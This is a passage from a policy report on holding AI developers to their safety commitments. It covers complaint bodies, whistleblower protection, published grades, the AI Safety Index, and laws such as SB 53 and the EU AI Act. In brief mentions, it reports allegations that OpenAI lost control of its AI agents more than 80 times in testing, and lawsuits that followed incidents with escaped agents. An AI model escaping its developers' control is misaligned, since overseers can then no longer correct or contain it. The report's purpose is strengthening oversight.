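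Some evaluators say companies' reluctance to share information limits them more than a lack of staff does. Reviewing compliance separately from safety would also help, because ordinary auditors could check dates, versions and signatures while specialists judged the tests themselves. Anthropic already works with both Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

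The rules against leaks could make the shortage worse. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a ban on organisations working at two labs at once would force it to end one. If the ban applied to individuals instead, METR could send different people to each lab and forbid them to share what they learn.

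## Hearing complaints

A team of reviewers can spend eleven weeks inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, and still miss a skipped test that one engineer knows about. A complaint procedure lets that engineer report it. Periodic reviews examine a company's conduct in general and happen on dates fixed in advance, whereas a complaint concerns a single alleged breach and can be filed the day after it happens. The complainant may also have evidence that no reviewer would think to request, such as a message telling the team to reuse last month's scores. The company then has to answer the allegation, and an outsider decides whether it kept its promise.

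A lack of complaints, like a lack of shadow reports, is weak evidence that a company is keeping its commitments, since a company with an open culture may well receive more complaints than one whose staff are afraid to speak up.

### From filing to remedy

Eight UN human rights committees hear complaints from individuals against governments that have agreed to the procedure. If a prisoner says that guards beat him, for example, he or his lawyer can file a written complaint, and the committee checks whether it is admissible. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner, 2023) lists the main conditions. The prisoner must have tried the courts in his own country and supported his claim with enough detail, and the events must have happened after the government accepted the procedure.

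The government normally has six months to reply, and the prisoner can comment on its answer. The committee then declares the complaint inadmissible, finds no violation or finds a violation. On average this takes four years from filing. If the committee finds a violation, it recommends remedies, such as releasing the prisoner, investigating the guards or paying compensation. The government has no legal duty to comply, but the committee asks it to report on its progress within 180 days.

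In urgent cases the committee can act before it decides a complaint. For example, if a government is about to deport someone who fears torture abroad, the committee can ask it to hold off until there is a decision.

### How often governments comply

*A Room Full of 'Views'* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2024) matches all the decisions that the committees published on such complaints between 1979 and 2019 with what governments did next. The committees found a violation in over 1,400 of these decisions. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, an article about the same data, governments complied with between 19 and 39 percent of those, depending on how compliance is counted. If a committee calls for a prisoner to be released and compensated, a government that only releases him scores zero on an all-or-nothing count and about half on one that gives partial credit.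 The scores rely on what both governments and complainants told the committees, so they are somewhat harder to inflate than scores based on governments' word alone.

Compliance fell in the early 2000s, when the committees began to issue many more decisions. It recovered in the early 2010s and has since stayed at around 40 percent.

Governments carried out requests for compensation least often, even though compensation is the remedy they provide most readily after losing in a regional human rights court. This is probably because some of those courts name a sum, while most UN committees rarely do. An official asked to pay "adequate compensation" has to work out a figure, defend it to the finance ministry and risk being told it is too low, so it is easier to do nothing.

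Precise recommendations fared worse in the study by Haglund and colleagues, probably because they asked for more. But naming a sum removes a step for the official without asking for more.

Governments with a competent and independent civil service complied more fully and faster. They were substantially more likely to comply when campaigners were also free to press them. The best performers were not all wealthy European countries, and include Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia as well as Switzerland and Finland. In a company, the equivalent would be a compliance office that can act without the product team's approval, and staff who can safely ask why it hasn't acted.

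### What legal force adds

When European governments designed their human rights system in 1949, the French politician Pierre-Henri Teitgen argued that recommendations and reports would never be enough and that "there must be a Court and Judges". The overall figures partly support him. Researchers put compliance with the European Court of Human Rights at 50 to 60 percent, well above the rate for the UN committees, which can only make requests. But the Inter-American Court's judgments are also binding, and researchers put compliance with them at only 14 percent, below the rate for the committees.

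These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the courts deal with different governments and order different remedies. The Inter-American Court often orders many reforms in one judgment, which makes full compliance harder. *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness* compares rulings on torture and inhuman treatment in Europe. This comparison is fairer because the European Court and two UN committees have ruled on the same right, often against the same countries.

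In cases about planned deportations, governments obeyed the committees as often as they obeyed the court. When the violation had already happened or was continuing, they obeyed the court more often overall. Weakly democratic governments complied equally rarely with both. According to the study, non-binding decisions work well when they are easy to obey, and a stronger institution helps as the stakes rise. Letting one person stay is easier than prosecuting police officers or rebuilding a prison.

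Some governments also have legal reasons to treat a UN committee's views differently from a court's decision. Ireland's Supreme Court said it would be "patently unacceptable" for such a committee's views to prevail over the decision of a proper court.

For AI developers, this suggests hearing complaints before a release where possible. A missing test takes days or weeks to run, and a company can fit it in while it prepares a launch. After the launch, the company may have to withdraw the product and admit that customers have been using an untested model. The comparison no longer holds if the test would take months while rivals carry on, because delaying a launch can harm a developer far more than cancelling a deportation harms a government.

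Schoner looked at the hardest cases, repressive governments that had agreed to let people complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. These governments committed fewer of the most severe physical abuses after the committee found a violation, but did not improve when someone merely filed a complaint or when the committee found no violation. The improvement was short-lived and came from cases where a campaign group or similar organisation had represented the victim. Such groups know how to publicise a ruling, though they may also pick the cases that are easiest to win.

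### Complaints against companies

The closest existing model for AI developers is a network of offices called National Contact Points. Fifty-two governments have each set one up to promote the OECD's guidelines on responsible business, which cover areas such as human rights, disclosure and consumer protection. Since 2000, anyone with an interest has been able to complain to them about a multinational company. The contact point first decides whether the complaint merits a closer look. If so, it offers mediation and then publishes a statement, often with recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone.

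Complaints rarely helped victims in the first fifteen years. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that help people to file complaints, studied 250 of them from communities, individuals and organisations in *Remedy Remains Rare*. According to SOMO's summary, *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, three led to better conditions for the victims, and a further 13 percent had some benefit, such as an improved company policy. Contact points often demanded burdensome amounts of evidence at the start. When a company refused to take part, most contact points were reluctant to say whether it had broken the guidelines.

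The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) covers 2025 and shows a busier system. Contact points received 120 complaints, more than twice the previous record, and closed 56:

| Outcome of the cases closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected at the first stage | 26 |
| Ended in agreement | 7 |
| No agreement, and a finding that the company broke the guidelines | 7 |
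| No agreement and no finding either way | 16 |

People in the last row waited years and never got a verdict. The average case that passed the first stage took 29 months, compared with the recommended 12 to 14. In 39 percent of the cases that ended without agreement, the main reason was that the company refused to enter mediation. That share was 64 percent two years earlier, so companies are entering mediation more often.

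OECD Watch and the OECD describe the same system differently, partly because they count different things. The OECD counts complaints from everyone and treats an agreement as a success. In its yearly reports, OECD Watch counts only complaints led by communities and campaign groups, and checks whether anyone received a remedy. Looking only at campaign groups' cases makes complaints seem much more likely to be accepted. In 2025 contact points accepted 86 percent of the campaign groups' complaints they closed, compared with 54 percent of all complaints and 39 percent of those from individuals.

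The choice also affects what counts as success. In a case about the sale of Telenor's business in Myanmar, the Norwegian company and its critics signed a memorandum during mediation but later disagreed about one of its central points, a scheme to help people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) says that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices, but that performance varies widely between countries. OECD Watch concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and wants binding regulation. Neither OECD Watch nor the OECD is a neutral judge, because OECD Watch has campaigned for such regulation for years and the OECD is reporting on offices that its own members run.

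A complaint against Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar as sustainable, eventually led to an agreement. In March 2019 three groups told the British contact point that Bonsucro had failed to act over alleged abuses in Cambodia by one of its members, the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol. Mediation failed. In January 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had readmitted Mitr Phol without proper checks. When officials followed this up in September 2024, the two sides started talking again, and they later settled the underlying dispute. The OECD doesn't describe the terms, so it is hard to say how much the Cambodian families gained. But the groups were able to bargain with a published finding that officials had followed up.

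Uber's drivers were less successful. In April 2021, an international drivers' alliance complained to the Dutch contact point about pay, safety and the way Uber blocks drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on the terms for mediation. In May 2025, the contact point found that Uber had broken the guidelines in three ways and recommended changes, including progress towards a living wage, but the drivers still had no agreement with the company.

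The ILO avoids some of these problems. Its Committee on Freedom of Association has handled more than 3,000 complaints against governments since 1951. It has an independent chair and members from governments, employers and unions. Only organisations can file, which keeps out many weak claims and protects individual workers from exposure. A government can face a complaint even if it never joined the relevant treaties, because the committee treats freedom of association as a duty that comes with ILO membership. If a government keeps failing to reply, the committee warns it and then decides the case without its answer.

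### Who could complain about an AI developer

As of December 2026, no complaint to a National Contact Point about a frontier developer's AI safety promises appears to be public. One could be in progress, since contact points sometimes withhold a company's name. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025), for example, refers to the company only as "a UK bank".

Someone could try this route. The US contact point received 16 percent of all complaints in the past three years, more than any other. The OECD expects the contact points' role in AI cases to evolve now that it has adopted guidance on responsible AI. But the guidelines don't require a company to follow its own safety framework, so a complainant would need another argument, such as that the company had misled the public. And at 29 months per case, a complaint about Gemini 3 Pro would have continued for more than two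 years after the model was discontinued.

| Possible complainant | What they might know | Where they can go now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Skipped tests and ignored warnings | The company's own channel, or the authorities |
| Outside testers | What the company withheld from them | Whatever their contract allows |
| Customers | How the released model behaves | Customer support, consumer or privacy regulators |
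| Campaign groups | Gaps between published promises and published results | The press, the authorities or a court |

Staff know the most about problems at their company and risk the most by reporting them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent expert body.

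In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

### What the channels promise

Companies now promise more in their policies than they did in 2024. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns the same month.

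How a developer treats whistleblowers matters as much as what its policy says. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on whether they publish a whistleblowing policy, how good it is and how they have treated people who spoke up. It calls Meta's policy "reasonable" in quality but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing other dissent. It also recommends that Z.ai and Alibaba establish and publicise a policy.

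California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. This is useful, but the company is still judging itself. The law also protects some staff who go to the authorities, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a falsified test log may have no protection.

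Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting warnings about a danger only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They prefer a federal bill that would protect warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. In August 2026 that bill and a similar amendment were before Congress.

A different clause of SB 53 matters more for someone who wants to report a broken promise. It protects covered staff who report a breach of the law itself, even if they don't predict 50 casualties. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow the framework it published to comply. But the protection depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic keeps a stricter voluntary policy alongside its compliance framework, so an employee could be protected when reporting a breach of the framework but not of the voluntary policy.

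### What became of public allegations

Campaign groups have had to act as both investigator and complainant. In February 2026, the Midas Project complained about the wording of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, alleging that the company had broken SB 53. A representative of California's Attorney General told Fortune (2026) that the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

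The group's next allegation concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires, which OpenAI published in May. In it, the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

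Anyone can see that the four tiers are missing from the published document. But OpenAI might have assigned them privately, and it could argue that it never promised to publish them. A complaints body could have asked the company about this and published the answer within weeks. Neither allegation appears to have led to a ruling by December.

The Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), but there is little reason to credit the Midas Project. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law and is mainly about the Hugging Face attack. The state does accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its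 AI agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, a voluntary body without subpoena power would get even less, unless developers had agreed beforehand to hand over records.

Four campaign groups went to court themselves the same month, asking for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business after a series of incidents with escaped agents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A court can impose a remedy that no review body could, but few people who notice a missing test can afford to sue five of the world's richest companies.

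A complaint under privacy law changed one AI developer's conduct. Canadian privacy commissioners began investigating ChatGPT in 2023. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, they concluded that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information to train its early models. Daily Sabah reports that the federal commissioner's office declared the complaint well-founded, and that OpenAI has since significantly narrowed the personal information it uses for training. OpenAI also plans to simplify its data export tools within six months, according to Dataconomy.

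Some of the provincial commissioners in that case can issue binding orders, so OpenAI risked more than a critical report. Legal powers also don't guarantee a quick answer. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a case page from the Austrian privacy group noyb, shows the group's complaint about false information from ChatGPT still pending after 19 months. The Austrian regulator had decided that it wasn't solely responsible for the case, and the file went to Ireland.

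### Designing a complaints procedure

A scheme for AI developers would first have to decide who may complain. The UN's rule that the complainant must be a victim would exclude most cases, because a skipped safety test usually has no victim yet. Anyone should be able to file a complaint, including an organisation acting for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. The Midas Project could then file in its own name while its source kept working at the developer.

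That openness means the body must screen complaints. More than a billion people use AI, and if one in a million of them complained each year, the body would receive more than a thousand complaints, many about rude chatbots or lost subscriptions. It could accept only those that quote a specific promise, say what the company did or failed to do, and give some reason to believe it. It should not ask for proof at this stage, because the proof is inside the company. National Contact Points mistakenly asked for proof for years. A rival might also file a complaint to embarrass a company before a launch, so complainants should have to tell the body confidentially who they work for and who is paying them.

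Confidentiality is hard to protect in small teams. If only three people knew about a skipped test, asking the company for that test's log is almost the same as naming the source. The body can reduce this risk by asking for every log from the same quarter. It should base its finding on those records rather than the employee's word, which also answers the company's fair objection that it cannot question an anonymous accuser. This approach takes more work and slows the case.

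Even complainants who use their own names can need protection from exposure. In September 2026 OECD Watch said it had received worrying reports that Indigenous representatives and campaigners who had filed a contact point complaint against the Norwegian energy company Statkraft were facing increased public exposure.

A voluntary body can't give someone their job back, but a developer can write the protection into employment contracts, which an employee could ask a court to uphold. Under the contract, nobody could lose pay, shares or a job for complaining in good faith, and no confidentiality clause would cover what employees tell the complaints body. If the company dismissed a complainant within, say, a year of the complaint, it would have to show the body evidence of an unrelated reason. Some employees would abuse this to avoid a deserved dismissal, and the body would sometimes have to tell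 a complainant that the company was right.

Deadlines should match the speed of the industry. The body could take one week to screen a complaint, give the company three weeks to reply, and take another month to reach a finding, for a total of about two months. If the company did not reply, the body would decide without it, as the ILO committee does. If a complaint concerned a model about to go on sale, the body could ask the company to run the disputed test first, much as UN committees ask governments to delay a deportation. The company could refuse, but it would have to do so in writing.

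Hearing complaints takes staff. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* attributes long delays partly to contact points having fewer than two permanent staff and often no budget of their own. If nine developers each faced five accepted complaints a year, and each complaint took one person three weeks, the body would need 135 working weeks a year, or about three full-time investigators.

The remedy needs as much care as the finding and should set specific actions and deadlines. For example, it could tell OpenAI to publish, within 14 days, GPT-6 Astra's tier for each of the four dangers, the date of each assessment and the name of the person who approved it. If OpenAI had never made the assessments, it would have to say so by the same date and carry them out within a further 30 days. A remedy that said only "OpenAI should strengthen its processes for assigning risk tiers" would let the company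 decide what to do and when it had done enough, the same defect that left so many people without compensation from their governments.

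## Publishing findings and bringing outside pressure to bear

Telling OpenAI to publish four risk tiers within 14 days hurts the company only if outsiders react, for example by cancelling a contract or drafting a bill, or if staff resign over it. Reviewers can't order anyone to do these things, but they can decide who learns of a finding, in what form, and when.

### Who could make a finding expensive

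Customers can leave if a competitor offers something as good. Most chatbot users will never read a safety finding, but companies that buy AI have lawyers and purchasing departments that might. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that business customers ask harder questions, though three companies are not much evidence. Customers can also press for fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic gave up the contract rather than agree.

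Investors can sell their shares or question the board. They are likely to care about a broken promise if it could lead to a lawsuit or a blocked launch, but may welcome a broken promise that gets a model to market sooner. Insurers can raise premiums, as the nuclear operators' insurer does after a bad inspection. Raising premiums doesn't require public outcry, but it only puts pressure on a developer that buys enough cover for the increase to matter, and the insurer has to trust the review.

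Employees may be the most attentive audience for published findings. They understand the tests, rivals want to hire them, and a developer can't train its next model without them. But many own shares in the company and would lose money if a finding delayed a launch.

When a company breaks a promise, legislators can write that promise into law. They have already used private assessments of AI companies. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index, in 2023, informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress. Courts can impose a penalty, but only if somebody sues and the company also broke a law by breaking its promise.

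### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Some of the best evidence that publicity changes companies' conduct comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has about 2,000 inspectors nationwide. In 2009 it began sending local news outlets and trade publications press releases about its worst cases, those with penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Two of its ten regions had already been doing this since 2002.

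Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's penalty cutoff for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory facing a $41,000 penalty was probably about as dangerous as one facing $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the first. If workplaces near the first factory then improved more than those near the second, the press release is the most likely reason.

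After a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Injuries also fell. A typical inspection cuts violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, so a neighbour's bad publicity had about one and a half times the effect of an inspection (73 ÷ 48 ≈ 1.5). A press release also reaches many workplaces at once, and Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from a single release.

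The effect appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that bad publicity gives workers leverage, and employers improve conditions to avoid trouble with them. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they can be very hard to replace, so a developer might also worry about their reaction.

OSHA's inspectors can enter a workplace and propose fines, and every press release announced a penalty, so neighbouring employers may have feared that they would be next. Because factories on both sides of the cutoff faced penalties, the study measures what publicity adds to enforcement and cannot show what publicity would do alone. Still, it suggests that an AI review body should name the company and the exact breach, because rivals that skipped the same test may change their conduct after reading about it.

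### Grading aid donors

Publish What You Fund, a British campaign group, produces the Aid Transparency Index, which grades governments and development banks on what they disclose about the aid they give. The group had no inspectors and no power to impose fines. In 2017 it had fewer than ten staff and a budget of about £600,000.

*A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) compares donors' openness before and after the index began to cover them, using data from 2006 to 2013, and also draws on more than 150 interviews. It concludes that the index changed donors' behaviour, mainly through senior officials who learned from the process, absorbed its standards and cared how they compared with their peers.

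Weaver (2018), in *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, adds that the officials were not mainly worried about losing money. Agencies whose main job was aid, such as USAID, responded much more than agencies for which aid was a sideline, such as the US Department of Defense. The group also worked with donors and outside reviewers to build and check its ratings, which made the ratings harder to dismiss.

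Of the schemes with good evidence, this one had the least enforcement. The closest thing to a penalty was that legislators who control aid budgets could use the grades against an agency. But donors had also promised one another in 2011 to publish their data in a common format, so some would have disclosed more even without the index. The index measured disclosure, which an agency can improve without giving better aid.

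If AI developers resemble aid agencies, grades will work best on companies whose leaders and staff want the respect of other safety researchers. A company that treats safety as a sideline, as the Defense Department treated aid, could ignore a bad grade for years.

### Listing countries through the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has 39 members, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards are not legally binding, but assessors rate each country against them. A country with too many failing marks gets time to improve, and if it doesn't improve enough, FATF puts it on a public list. Most listed countries go on the milder "grey list".

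The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks make this list costly for the countries on it. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) finds that international banks moved resources away from listed countries. In a talk about her later book, Morse explains how this happens. Banks have to check risky customers more closely, and a customer's country is an important measure of risk. After a listing, payments to and from the country slow down and cost more, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks then press their government to meet the standards.

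Governments responded to the list, and nearly all the countries on it adopted a strong law against terrorist financing within five years, compared with about a quarter of the others. In 2009 none of the countries that later went on the list had such a law, while about a fifth of the others did. A head start therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the listed countries had more room to improve.

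There was a great deal of enforcement in the background, though it was directed at banks. Regulators fined them close to $2 billion in 2021 for failures in these checks, and Standard Chartered has paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey, a member.

Other researchers question whether markets punish the countries on the list (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*). Statistical tests found no link between listing and bank lending, two kinds of investment or World Bank aid. Banks have dozens of other lists to consult and can buy detailed information about individual clients. On this view, governments obey because they believe a listing will hurt them, whether or not it does.

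Newer evidence suggests that the damage is real. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) used the exact dates of FATF's announcements and found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list. The measures differ enough that the size of the damage remains uncertain.

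Expecting punishment might be enough to influence AI developers at first. But a company that received a bad grade and lost no customers would soon stop expecting it. Banks have to screen their customers, but no comparable group of firms has to treat a developer as risky because it failed a review. Government purchasing offices could do so if their rules required them to read the findings.

Pressure applied through other firms is also hard to target. Morse says that international banks have withdrawn from much of the Caribbean, partly because of the cost of these checks, and that for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. If customers dropped an AI developer after one bad finding, some of the harm would fall on people who depended on its products but had made no commitments themselves.

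### Grading the response

A finding soon drops out of the news, so reviewers need an occasion to publish again. When a UN committee upholds a complaint, the government has six or twelve months to remedy the violation. *Improving domestic compliance with UN treaty body decisions* (Crivet, 2020) describes how some committees then grade the government's response. Some call it satisfactory, partially satisfactory or unsatisfactory, or record that there was none. Others use letter grades, and these would be easy to adapt to a case like OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

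| Grade | Meaning at the UN | Possible equivalent for the missing tiers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Largely satisfactory response | OpenAI publishes all four tiers, with dates and names |
| B | Some action, but more needed | It publishes the tiers without the dates |
| C | A reply that does not carry out the recommendation | It sends a link to its older framework |
| D | No report, even after reminders | It does not answer |
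| E | Action contrary to the recommendation | It deletes the promise to assign tiers |

Grade E would be particularly useful for AI developers, because it covers a company that responds to criticism by weakening the promise.

The grades depend on a published deadline. As soon as it passes, the reviewer can record a failure without new evidence. Journalists also know in advance when to follow up. A company with a good reason for delay could publicly ask for more time.

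Crivet also reports that governments answer late or stall, and that the committees lack the money to pursue them. The grades are hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know the UN system, and governments often fail to translate or circulate the decisions. Crivet offers no evidence that grading alone makes governments comply more. An AI review body could avoid the worst of these problems at very little cost by keeping a single public page for each company, listing every recommendation with its deadline and current grade.

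### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI developers since December 2024. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

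The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, and then averages the six area grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. The table compares these results with those in the Future of Life Institute's previous and first editions. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* called the first edition's grades "brutal".

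| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
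| Mistral AI | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Letter grades make some small changes look large. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas, one reviewer marking OpenAI a letter higher in one area would add 0.024 points (1 ÷ 42), roughly enough to restore the C+. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is too much to explain this way.

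Even those falls may not mean the companies behaved worse. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use of models, so a company could lose points for something earlier panels had not been asked to grade.

The index also doesn't test whether companies keep their promises. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and the reviewers criticised it, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The four indicators in that area cover how a framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. None of them specifically measures whether the company followed its framework or weakened it.

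The institute admits some other limitations. It relies mainly on what companies publish, has to assume that their official reports are true, and cannot assess how well they guard their model weights. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios notes. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could keep every promise and still do badly on both. But these are two of 37 indicators, and reviewers worried about AI risk would tend to lower every company's grades, which wouldn't explain why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral.

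Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

### What companies changed after being graded

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, though there was little interest at first. Meta answered in 2026 after the previous edition urged it to, but xAI, which had always answered before, stopped.

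Whistleblowing policies are a more substantial case. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to match it. By December, Google DeepMind had shared details of its policy, and Anthropic had shared more of its own and promised to publish it soon. The index may well have helped, but California passed its whistleblower rules in the same months, so nobody can tell how much.

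Other recommendations had no visible effect. In December 2025 the institute told Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish safety frameworks, and it repeated the advice seven months later. It twice told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their risk thresholds measurable.

The transparency index run by Wan and colleagues gives clearer evidence that grading can change what companies disclose. In 2023 the researchers scored companies on what was already public, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports on the same 100 indicators, and 14 did. These reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, and the average score rose to 58.

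The improvement didn't last, and the average fell to 40.69 in 2025. The researchers had changed the indicators and added less open companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the averages are hard to compare. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

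Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can pull the worst companies up towards the average without giving the others much reason to improve. This is another reason for reviewers to judge each promise separately, because a company with a respectable average would still have to explain any promise it broke.

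### The laws behind the promises

Three laws now cover part of what the companies promised.

| Law | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
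| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements.

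SB 53 matches two of the three tests of an honest commitment fairly closely. It forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires the developer to follow the framework. It is much less strict about weakened promises. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and the state doesn't have to approve either.

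The fines differ greatly in size. Gallagher says California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in yearly revenue when she wrote, and a fine of 3 percent of that would be about $600 million.

In the invented figures used earlier, a developer that would lose 2,000 by keeping its promise has an expected loss of 240 if it breaks the promise and 250 if it rewrites it. California's fine barely changes this. If the EU fine applied, the developer would lose 900 instead of 300 when exposed, and its expected loss from breaking the promise would rise to 720 (0.8 × 900). It would then rewrite the promise instead, as it might when detection improves.

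Governments also have powers that don't depend on a developer's commitments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A developer may fear such an order more than a million-dollar fine.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Companies choose what to promise, but publishing a promise can have legal consequences. Most directly, SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue a large developer that breaks a promise in its compliance framework.

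A second route is consumer law, which generally forbids companies to mislead their customers. In 1998 a campaigner sued Nike in California over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that free speech protected the statements, but the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. An AI developer that falsely told customers it tests every model could face a similar claim. The claimant would have to show that the statement was misleading, so "we test every model before release" is far riskier than "we take testing seriously".

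The EU AI Act offers a third route. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model and the developer offers to take safety measures, the Commission can make that offer binding. It must also consider promises made under the code of practice when it sets a fine.

Each of these routes gives companies a reason to promise less in documents a court could enforce. Anthropic's California compliance framework already contains less than its voluntary policy.

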